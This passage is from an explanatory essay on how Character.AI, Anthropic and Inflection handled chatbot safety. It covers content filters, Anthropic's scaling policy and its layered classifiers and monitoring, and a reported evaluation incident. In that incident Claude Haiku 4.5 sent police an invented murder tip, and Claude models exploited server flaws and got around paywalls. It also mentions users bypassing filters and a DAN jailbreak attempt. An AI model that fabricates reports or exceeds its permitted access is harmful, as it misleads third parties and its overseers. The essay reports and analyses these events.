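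The rules on age are harder to date. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service*, a summary of a later version, gives a minimum age of 13, or 16 in Europe, and says the terms do not explain how the company checks users' ages. The terms at launch may have been different. A parent told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Apple's app store had rated the app 12+ in 2023. Garcia alleges that Apple's and Google's stores both rated it as safe for children under 13 until about July 2024. Her side tested the service in June 2024 by opening an account as a 13-year-old. There is no sign that teenagers got a separate version or a stricter filter during this period.

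Character.AI restricted sexual content more tightly than it restricted who could use the product. A 13-year-old could spend hours confiding in a character, although getting pornography from one was difficult.

Only the company could monitor conversations, because creators could see how many people had talked to their characters but not what anyone had said. The company stored the conversations on its own servers and could remove characters, as it did with a Hitler character. But in April 2023 it had only 22 employees, 21 of them engineers, so it had nothing like Google's "responsible innovation" team.

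Google was still asking for more caution in early 2024, now as the owner of Google Play. Insurance Journal (2025), citing The Information, reports that Google warned Character.AI it might remove the app from the store over concerns about teenagers' safety, and that Character.AI responded by strengthening its filters. The claim comes from one unnamed former employee. If it is right, at least some of Character.AI's output controls came from outside pressure rather than from anything its founders brought from Google.

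### The protests against the filter

Many users hated the filter. In January 2023, the company posted on Reddit that it would not support pornographic content "at any point in the future". PiunikaWeb's *Character AI NSFW toggle could eventually become a premium perk* (2023) reports that a petition for a switch to turn off the filter collected more than 20,000 signatures in three months. A smaller petition, *Make Character AI Filter Free* (2023), called the filter "too restrictive" and gathered 2,155 signatures. Users who could not discuss the filter on the company's official forum set up their own forums. On the podcast, Shazeer called the backlash "a bit of protest".

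The protests, including a petition, are good evidence that the filter existed and blocked much of what users wanted. They also suggest that the company was willing to annoy its keenest users and pass up some income. Replika, a rival companion app that had at first allowed sexual content, had 250,000 paying subscribers. PiunikaWeb's writer expected Character.AI to give in and sell an unfiltered version, but it didn't.

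They are weaker evidence that the filter worked well. One forum specialised in tips for getting round it, which was possible with patience. Fanlore records complaints that the filter cut off kisses but let through extreme violence and, often, less conventional sexual material. Users also shared a script that displayed the replies the filter had removed. This suggests the model generated those replies and the site then hid them, whereas LaMDA was meant to discard unsafe candidates before a user received anything.

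The complaints were also overwhelmingly about sex. Users had no reason to organise a petition about how the filter handled somebody talking about suicide, or a lonely user who had stopped seeing friends, so the complaints provide little evidence about either.

### Growth and money

Character.AI grew quickly. The earliest detailed figures come from Bello (2022), who worked there and posted them a few days after ChatGPT's release. The Decoder later reported on the number of characters and visits, and Sacra's market-research profile, *Character.AI*, covers early 2024.

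| Date | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Hundreds of thousands of interactions in the first three weeks | The Spokesman-Review |
| December 2022 | 350,000 characters; more than 1 billion words generated a day | Bello |
| March 2023 | 2.7 million characters; users spending two hours a day on average | Wang |
| April 2023 | More than 100 million visits a month | PiunikaWeb |
| September 2023 | More than 20 billion messages from users since launch | Shazeer and Wang |
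| 2023 | 16 million characters; over 200 million visits a month; about 5 million app users | The Decoder |
| Early 2024 | 20 million monthly users, spending 75 minutes a day on average | Sacra |

Most of these numbers came from the company or its investors. Shazeer explained that the two-hour average counted only people who had sent a message that day, so people who had tried the service once and never returned did not lower it. The lower figure for 2024 may reflect a different way of counting or a real drop.

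In March 2023, Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment that valued Character.AI at $1 billion, though it had no revenue. Quartz's *A startup founded by former Google employees claims that users spend two* put its total funding that year at $190 million, and Garcia gives $193 million. In May 2023 the company began selling a $9.99 monthly subscription that let people skip the queue at busy times and get faster replies. It also announced a partnership with Google's cloud business for computing power, so Google was now earning money from a chatbot of the kind it had refused to release.

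The subscription covered only a small part of the company's costs. Garcia, drawing on press reports, puts the company's spending at $30 million a month in 2024 and its paying subscribers at about 139,000. Those subscribers would have brought in roughly $1.4 million a month, less than a twentieth of what it spent. By July 2024, Huang reported in The Information, larger rivals had eroded the company's early lead and it seemed likely to need one of them. The next month, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders.

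### Who pays for learning in public

The founders argued that people would benefit from the chatbot immediately. Shazeer told the Post that the pandemic had left millions of people isolated or lonely and needing someone to talk to. De Freitas encouraged his mother to practise her English on the chatbot. Wang reported that one user had written "the AI convinced me not to drop out of high school", and that others had found emotional support.

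These stories may well be true, but a company and its investor chose them, and they don't show how many other users ended up worse off. They do point to an easily overlooked drawback of Google's policy. If a chatbot can comfort a lonely person, keeping it in the laboratory for two years leaves that person without it.

Shazeer also thought developers were bad at guessing what a chatbot was for. Billions of people could invent their own uses, so he wanted to "get something out there and let users decide what they think it's good for". He told Wang that a company building an AI doctor would have to go slowly to avoid giving false information, but that an AI friend could launch quickly because it was "just entertainment" and making things up was part of the fun. He asked what standard anyone holds a comic book to. He wanted to push ahead now, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems".

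Users did not distinguish between a chatbot that acted as a friend and one that acted as a doctor, and Shazeer knew this. He had told the No Priors podcast a few months earlier that lonely or troubled people were using the service because they needed someone to talk to, and that someone might post that a video-game character was their new therapist. He called the emotional uses "just terrific". Unlike a comic book, a chatbot answers when someone confides in it, and a disclaimer about fiction doesn't make a conversation about self-harm entertainment.

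The founders' last argument was that a product improves through use. They mostly meant that the model would become smarter and more appealing, but use can also expose faults to fix. If Character.AI's average reply ran to 50 words, the billion words a day that Bello reported would have been 20 million replies a day, over 400 times the number of turns in Google's whole LaMDA safety dataset. Rare problems that Google's crowdworkers missed would turn up among that many replies. So might problems such as dependence, which develop slowly and which nobody can find in a single conversation. The Hitler character is a small example of this process. A user made it, and the company removed it and started working on restrictions.

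However, a company can learn from a fault only after someone encounters it. Google had paid people to look for LaMDA's faults, while Character.AI's users, some of them children, came across faults while relying on the characters for companionship or advice. A correction mainly benefits the company and later users, and doesn't help the person who was already hurt. Garcia argues that the company, its founders and Google should bear such losses because, unlike a family, they can spread the cost.

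User feedback also reveals some faults much more readily than others. People complained loudly when the filter interrupted them or a character forgot their name. A teenager who was coming to depend on a character would more likely have rated it highly and returned the next day, which would have looked like success in the company's figures. To notice the problem, Character.AI's staff would have had to look for it, perhaps by following a few hundred adult volunteers for several months before opening the service to everyone. The limited release that the founders had once wanted from Google could have served that purpose.

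## Anthropic holds back Claude and writes rules for release, 2022 to 2026

When Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, Anthropic already had a working chatbot that it had chosen not to release. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's statement of its strategy, dates the first version of Claude to spring 2022. Anthropic "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". OpenAI later released ChatGPT. By the time the statement came out in March 2023, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had shrunk. It launched Claude commercially that month.

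This is Anthropic's own account, published after ChatGPT's success, when Anthropic might have wanted people to know that it could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. There is some outside support for it. In *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, an online discussion of the statement, one participant recalls that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees while Anthropic was still holding Claude back.

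### The fear of starting a race

Anthropic mentions the decision in a passage about research that makes AI more capable. It says it generally doesn't publish such research because it does not want to speed up AI progress. Elsewhere in the statement, it warns that rapid progress could set off "competitive races" in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. A chatbot much better than anything the public had seen might have pushed rivals to hurry.

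Google said it was worried about what its chatbot would say to users, while Anthropic worried that other companies would start racing once they had seen Claude. A chatbot that invents facts is unfit for release until its developer fixes it, regardless of what competitors do, but a company has much less reason to fear starting a race once another company has started one. Anthropic could therefore release Claude after ChatGPT came out without claiming that the model had become any safer.

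Self-interest explains Anthropic's decision less easily than Google's, since a new company had little to protect. Still, nobody knew in the spring of 2022 how many people would want a chatbot, so Anthropic may not have realised how much it was giving up. It could also use Claude as a subject for its research without releasing it.

Holding Claude back may not have slowed anyone down. The participant who recalled the leak guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive Claude demo. Another replied that Anthropic could have shown restraint and still made OpenAI feel pressure to hurry. If the guess is right, Anthropic gave up the advantage of releasing first but still helped start the race.

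Anthropic believes that some dangers appear only in the most advanced models, and that a company has to build such models to study them. *Core views* acknowledges that this could speed up development of the technology Anthropic fears, and promises public commitments to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if they meet safety standards. Six months later, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

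### Four thresholds for dangerous abilities

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals only with catastrophic risks, such as a weapon that could kill millions, and leaves out most of what worried Google about LaMDA. Under the policy, Anthropic names an ability that would make a model dangerous, checks whether a new model has it, and chooses safeguards based on the result. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force in December 2026, sets four thresholds.

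| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain one and use it | Filters on conversations, vetting of users who need exemptions, rewards for finding weaknesses, protection against theft of the weights |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace one of the few hundred experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of topics, and warnings to policymakers |
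| Sabotage by the AI itself | Use its access inside an important organisation, such as an AI company, to make a later catastrophe much more likely | Regular reports on the model's abilities and behaviour and on how Anthropic monitors it |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Much stronger security, logging of all critical AI development, tests of the model's motives, outside review |

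The last threshold requires the pace of progress to double, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause of much of the increase. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful. Together, these give a ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so the improvement would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

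### How Anthropic tests a model

A test can easily make a model look weaker than it is. A model that solves a problem on one try in ten will usually fail a single attempt. But a determined criminal can try twenty times, and in twenty independent attempts the model will succeed at least once about 88% of the time. Testers therefore have to draw out a model's full ability, for example by taking the best of several answers or letting it reason step by step.

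The first version of the policy fixed many details in advance, including which tests to run, how often to run them, and a safety margin meant to leave time to prepare before a model became dangerous. Anthropic did not fully comply. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the required margin. It said these lapses posed minimal risk.

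Anthropic also changed its rules that month. It now has to make the case that a model is far enough from each threshold, rather than run a fixed list of tests. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. This is reasonable, because tests go out of date quickly, but the change also makes the policy harder to enforce. An outsider can much more easily see whether a model failed a test Anthropic chose a year earlier than show that an argument by its own experts is wrong.

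### The safeguards for a dangerous model

Anthropic calls its stricter set of protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In its 2024 plans, it described four layers of protection against misuse, such as someone asking Claude how to grow a dangerous virus and pretending that the question is for a novel.

1. Anthropic first considers who is asking. A vetted vaccine laboratory might have permission to discuss subjects that Claude refuses to discuss with the public.
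2. A separate program, called a classifier, examines the question. Another scores the answer while Claude is writing it and can stop it partway through.
3. If the answer gets through, a cheap AI model scans the conversation later and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model for a closer look.
4. If the trick about the novel turns out to work, Anthropic changes its defences and retrains the classifiers to recognise it.

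Anthropic's classifiers focus on a few very dangerous subjects, unlike LaMDA's general safety filter. ASL-3 also includes security for the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run Claude without these safeguards.

### Who decides

Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to go ahead. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic created to help keep the company to its public mission.

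The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, such as an argument that Claude adds little danger because other models are just as capable. Outside review is required if a model passes the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They publish their criticisms but can't stop a release.

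Dario Amodei usually has much of the final say over Anthropic's products. Google's executives had similar power under its AI Principles, but Anthropic publishes its thresholds and reasoning, so critics can at least see when they change.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic records every revision in a changelog, and its website still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026.

| Version and date | Added or changed | Loosened or dropped |
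|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels, and a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on abilities and safeguards | Fixed tests; testing every three months, now six; automatic stricter safeguards for models able to copy themselves and survive unaided |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping states with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction; two thresholds for AI research in place of one | A promise to define the next level's tests before they were needed |
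| 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection of the weights from sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; a public "roadmap" of safety goals; some outside review | The promise to pause whatever rivals did |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | A looser reading of the research threshold, under which doubling researchers' productivity might have counted |
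| 3.2, April 2026 | Power for the trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; new rules on updates between Risk Reports | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A duty to disclose each cut in a public Risk Report | Full reports for all regular staff, now for at least 200 employees; a broader reading of the research threshold |

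Some of the loosening is fairly easy to defend. Anthropic said that testing every three months forced its staff to rush, and that meeting its original threshold for self-replication did not make a model dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

The change in version 2.2 is more awkward because it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard just before Anthropic had to meet it. It took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 eight days later. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that criminals were more likely to misuse Claude by finding a trick that many people could use than by recruiting an employee to steal the weights.

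Version 3.1 clarified that passing the research threshold requires overall progress to double, which doubling researchers' productivity may not achieve. Under version 3.4, AI could do much of the research without a model passing this part of the test. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools made up the difference, the pace would stay the same, so it wouldn't count as an acceleration. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway growth, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But passing it can trigger outside review and some of the remaining promises to delay, so making it harder to pass weakens those too.

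### The end of the promise to pause

The biggest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out by itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

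Anthropic argues that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If it stopped and less careful companies continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research. According to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the new version also gave practical reasons: the thresholds had proved less clear than expected, governments were moving slowly, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements for the highest safety levels.

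The argument depends on whether a pause by Anthropic would influence anyone else. If rivals ignored it, the public would get little protection and Anthropic would fall behind. The old promise would have been much more valuable if a pause persuaded governments to act or embarrassed rivals into stopping. Anthropic couldn't know which would happen when it gave up the promise. Version 3.4 notes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

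Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have passed the threshold for automated research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If strong evidence shows that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions.

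If Anthropic and two rivals were a month apart and one rival was careless, neither promise would apply. The first wouldn't because Anthropic would have no clear lead, and the second wouldn't because the careless company couldn't show that its models were safe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it would not have to. The promises therefore require the least of Anthropic in a close race with a reckless rival, when a delay might be most needed.

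Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 because it didn't want to start a race, but by 2026 it was treating the likelihood of a race as a reason not to bind itself.

### Opus 4 and the restricted Mythos models

The first model Anthropic released under ASL-3 was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The company added the stricter safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could significantly help an amateur build a weapon, though it had not established this. Anyone could still use Opus 4, but the safeguards limited what they could get from it, mostly on subjects such as biological weapons.

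Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to selected technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Google had refused this kind of staged access for Meena, though Anthropic chose its partners mainly so that they could fix their own software.

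Keeping a model from the public does not protect against every risk in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a later model, Mythos 5, and another it calls only "Model 2". It concludes that a model with bad aims is more likely to cause catastrophic harm when used inside Anthropic, where it could interfere with the company's own work, than when used by outside customers. Anthropic therefore has to monitor its models during internal use and testing, even when it restricts their release.

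### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in a report called *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says, citing the report, that Anthropic had told Claude to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from filling in forms. On a page with a police tip form, Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named there, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

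The police system marked Claude's fake murder tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and the public disclosure came 11 days later. Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticized the company for taking two months to tell them.

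This was a failure of monitoring, because the tip was in Anthropic's logs for ten weeks before any person or program flagged it. During those weeks, Anthropic published its August Risk Report, which has sections on monitoring models during evaluations and keeping them in isolated test environments. For models that can automate research, the company aims for an "eyes on everything" system, in which AI analyses records of all critical development work. Haiku 4.5 was nowhere near able to automate research, and a test on random websites may not have seemed critical.

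The report also describes Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions to reach data that the owners offered only for a fee. These actions are closer to the dangers in Anthropic's policy than a tip in a spam folder, because a model that works around obstacles during a test might do the same when more is at stake.

To Anthropic's credit, it found the tip itself and, six weeks before selling shares to the public, published an account that damaged its reputation. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This response was substantial, but it came after the models had acted on other people's websites. Withholding Haiku 4.5 from customers would not have prevented the tip, because Anthropic was the only user involved.

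### Whether safety is a brand

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's caution is partly marketing. The Effective Altruism Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises one version of the charge, which is that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. It then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. *Core views* does not explicitly promise such restraint, but the 2022 decision would naturally have given people that impression.

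Anthropic's pace adds to the suspicion. Between February and August 2026, it produced Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) charges that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control and plans to use its lead for safety research when it gets there. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have sped everyone up in return for a few weeks of caution.

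The criticism grew sharper around the share offering of 19 November 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that day, calling for a ban on using AI to build ever more capable AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

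A reputation for care is worth money to Anthropic, as Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks this commercial advantage spreads one company's caution to others.

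Amodei and his critics both expect caution to be profitable, so evidence that it is can't settle their argument. How Anthropic behaves when caution loses it business matters more. Amodei replies that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The 2022 decision is the clearest example, because OpenAI won the public's attention with a chatbot while Claude remained unreleased. Restricting Mythos Preview also meant turning away customers, although announcing that a model is too dangerous for general sale advertises how capable it is.

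Anthropic has also sometimes done more than its rules required. In February 2026, it judged that Opus 4.6 had not passed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy containing that threshold. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached one of its new safety goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to look for ways round its filters on biological weapons. Meeting that goal early is some evidence that Anthropic works towards non-binding goals.

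In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz credits the company with some good choices that required substantial sacrifices, but calls others "deeply disappointing". In a later article, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he questions Amodei's evidence about recruits, because people who want a job at Anthropic know they have to fit its culture and may exaggerate how much they care about its safety practices. He also objects that a race to the top does little good if the top is still "woefully inadequate". This objection differs from the complaint that Anthropic's caution is branding, because the company could be sincere and still not be careful enough.

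AI executives accept a sizable chance that the technology will destroy humanity, and say they can't stop the race, only run it more safely than their competitors. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that anyone who sincerely believes this has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. Anthropic does campaign for regulation, and according to MarketNews, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its scaling policy. It is doubtful that this amounts to everything possible, and the end of Anthropic's promise to pause makes the case harder to argue.

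On 30 November, eleven days after the share offering, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Nolan reports a delay in training. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of the next model's initial training from November to January. If so, Anthropic was not withholding a finished model, as it had in 2022, and outsiders can't easily check when training would otherwise have begun.

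Anthropic said it would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its behaviour, and might extend the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, mostly away from building models, which was a real sacrifice. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors do not seem to have minded. They may have liked the caution or been reacting to something else, such as rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

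He also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself. The shorter period follows the reasoning of version 3.0, under which Anthropic asks for stricter rules for the whole industry than it will accept alone.

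## Inflection designs Pi as a supportive companion, 2023 to 2026

Inflection's caution was mostly about ordinary conversation and what a chatbot should say to someone who is lonely, angry or upset, whereas Anthropic's rules are mainly about catastrophes. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, had led the Google team responsible for building LaMDA into search, according to SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of LinkedIn and Google DeepMind release a chatbot* (2023), and left frustrated that he couldn't launch it. In early 2022 he founded Inflection with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. They soon raised $225 million and trained their own language models.

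The founders made Inflection a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh society's interests as well as shareholders'. Suleyman called the structure experimental and said it would not solve every problem.

The best-supported release date for Inflection's chatbot, Pi, whose name stands for "personal intelligence", is 2 May 2023. SiliconANGLE reported the public release on 2 May, and Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, wrote on 3 May that Pi had debuted the day before. Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023), in *An Inflection point*, announce the release as happening "today", and Inflection's website dates the post 8 March 2023, but that date is probably an error. ITPro later gave January 2023, but the same article places Suleyman at Google when ChatGPT appeared, although he had left ten months earlier.

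Inflection opened Pi to test users first. Konrad reports that they had been trying it for several months and that Inflection was keeping its most advanced models unreleased. Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* says the industry should replace "launch and iterate" with "iterate and launch", testing a model many times before the public gets it. A model that failed Inflection's internal tests could not launch. This approach is much closer to Google's position than to Noam Shazeer's wish to launch as fast as possible, although Inflection set the tests and judged the results itself.

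### How Inflection made Pi seem kind

Inflection trained Pi's tone with a version of the human-preference method, in which people compare replies. For example, a user might write that their sister hasn't called since an argument. One reply lists five ways to repair a relationship, and another says the silence must be hard and asks what the argument was about. If raters prefer the second, training makes similar replies more likely. Suleyman told Greylock, the investment firm where he and Hoffman also worked, that Pi learned from tens of thousands, and in some cases millions, of such comparisons. People wrote some of the example replies, and other versions of the AI produced the rest.

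Inflection hired about 600 part-time "teachers" for this work, including therapists, according to a New York Times article by Erin Griffith that the NZ Herald reprinted. Their job was to make Pi more accurate, more sensitive and, where appropriate, more light-hearted, whereas Google's crowdworkers had not rated LaMDA's replies for kindness.

Several other choices made Pi seem attentive:

- Its replies were short and often ended in a question. Suleyman thought 10 or 20 exchanges could draw out what a person really wanted to discuss. Kahn reports that short replies were also a safety measure, because they gave Pi less room to say something creepy or inappropriate.
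- Pi could remember 100 turns of conversation, even if the user logged out or moved from the website to WhatsApp. Someone who had asked for help with a dinner party might later get a question about how it went.
- Pi had one personality, which Inflection wrote. It might pick up a user's favourite expressions, but it kept its own style and didn't always agree. Suleyman wanted it to be clear that Pi was "distinct and separate from you".

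Because Pi had a fixed personality, Inflection could test how it responded to grief or anger and expect it to respond in roughly the same way in every conversation. Character.AI had given up that control by letting users write the characters.

Inflection also left out abilities that other companies were advertising. Pi would not write code, essays or marketing plans. Suleyman told Kahn that this made it "more constrained and hopefully a little bit more safe".

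None of this made Pi reliable on facts, and concern about factual errors was one of Google's reasons for holding LaMDA back. Pi accused Griffith of expressing opinions she hadn't expressed. When Forbes reporters asked about their colleague Konrad, Pi attributed part of another journalist's career to him. Inflection released Pi despite its unreliability, with a warning to users that it could be wrong.

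### The limits and who checked them

Suleyman described most of Pi's limits in interviews at the launch. Inflection later wrote more of them down, especially in its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) and a help page, *Why did Pi refuse to answer my question or prompt?*. The most useful outside check is Gizmodo's *This 'Companion' AI Chatbot Convinced Me to Find a Therapist*, for which a reporter tried to get around the limits and then talked to Pi about a death in the family.

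| Limit | What Inflection said | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| No romance or sex | Pi refuses politely but firmly | No known test |
| Open about being an AI | Pi gives a notice in the first chat, and again if a user asks | Pi told Gizmodo's reporter that it couldn't be hungry or tired, or have human experiences |
| Not a therapist | Pi makes this clear if someone tries to use it as one | It told the same reporter so, and later suggested seeing a therapist |
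| Distress and self-harm | Pi acknowledges the distress, gives local crisis contacts and may pause the chat | No known test |
| Harmful requests | Inflection tested Pi with hostile prompts | It refused to invent bullying nicknames or help pick a lock |
| Adults only | Pi is suitable only for people aged 18 or over | No known test of enforcement |

Gizmodo's reporter used a well-known trick, telling Pi to act as a chatbot called DAN that could "do anything now". Pi accepted the name but kept to its limits. This is encouraging, but it was one person's attempt around the launch, and the reporter thought other methods might work. Konrad had even less opportunity to test Pi, because he saw it before the launch on a screen Suleyman shared.

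The lack of an outside test matters most for self-harm. Konrad asked Inflection how it could tell that a user was upset, and it did not elaborate. A system that recognises "I want to hurt myself" might still miss the risk when someone says they have found a new home for their dog and won't need the flat after Friday. Inflection says in its protocol that it runs its own tests for replies that could encourage suicide, but the protocol includes no results.

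Inflection wrote the protocol in December 2025 to comply with a California law on companion chatbots. Suleyman and Simonyan had left by then, so it can't be credited entirely to them. But Suleyman had already said in 2023 that Pi would direct people in danger to professional help.

ConductAtlas records an earlier version of Inflection's privacy policy that barred only children under 13. Instead of checking ages, the company relied on deleting those children's data when it learned of it. In a later record, the minimum age is 18, as in the protocol. Pi's listing in Apple's app store has carried a 17+ rating. A limit of 18 is stricter than the 13 in Character.AI's terms, but it does little if a 14-year-old can simply ignore it.

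Inflection AI's *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy* (2025) says that programs look for forbidden content, staff may review messages that users flag, and the company can suspend accounts. These measures would catch someone trying to get Pi to produce abusive content more easily than someone who talks to it every night because they have stopped calling their friends, which breaks no rule and gives the user nothing to flag.

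### Comfort, practice and dependence

Suleyman argued for an emotionally supportive chatbot because many people have nobody to confide in. He told Greylock that social support makes people more confident and resilient, and that AI could make it as widely available as smartphones. Hoffman added that Pi could help someone prepare for a difficult conversation with a friend, but he didn't want it to replace the friend.

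Both reporters who tried Pi found it helpful. Griffith was overwhelmed on a Monday morning, and Pi's advice to break up her to-do list, though obvious, worked because it was about her own tasks. Pi gently encouraged Gizmodo's reporter, who had put off looking for a therapist, to find one. That conversation fits Hoffman's idea of a chatbot that sends people back to other people.

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Griffith that "the performance of empathy is not empathy", and that companionship is one of the few areas where people need people. Her objection would apply even if Pi never gave bad advice. Adam Miner, a Stanford researcher and licensed psychologist, was more concerned about power and accountability. A chatbot can draw on the whole internet and remember forever what someone tells it, and no licensing board can discipline it.

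The qualities that make Pi comforting could also make people depend on it. Griffith's friends and family were busy and had heard her complaints before, while Pi had "infinite time and patience". Someone who can talk to Pi instead may call friends less often. Pi may also be poor practice for a hard conversation, since it was mostly kind when Griffith tried to pick a fight, and an angry boss probably won't be.

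Inflection's main answer to the risk of dependence was its business model. *Why create personal AI?* (Suleyman, 2023) blames social media's harms partly on companies that earn more the longer people stay on their platforms. Suleyman wanted users to pay for Pi eventually, so that Inflection would have no reason to hold their attention. Hoffman said it would be fine if someone used Pi for only five minutes.

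Charging users would remove the advertiser's motive, but a company that sells subscriptions still loses revenue when a customer no longer needs it. Pi was also free at launch, so Inflection was describing a business it didn't yet have. And Suleyman told Greylock that he expected people's relationship with Pi to become "ever-present", which is hard to reconcile with five minutes.

### What research says about dependence

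The arguments above can't establish how often chatbots make people lonelier. A better test is to assign people at random to different kinds of chatbot use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and others talked to a more engaging one. The team also varied whether people had personal conversations, practical conversations or conversations about anything they liked.

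People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. They did assign the type of conversation, and personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence, compared with open-ended chats.

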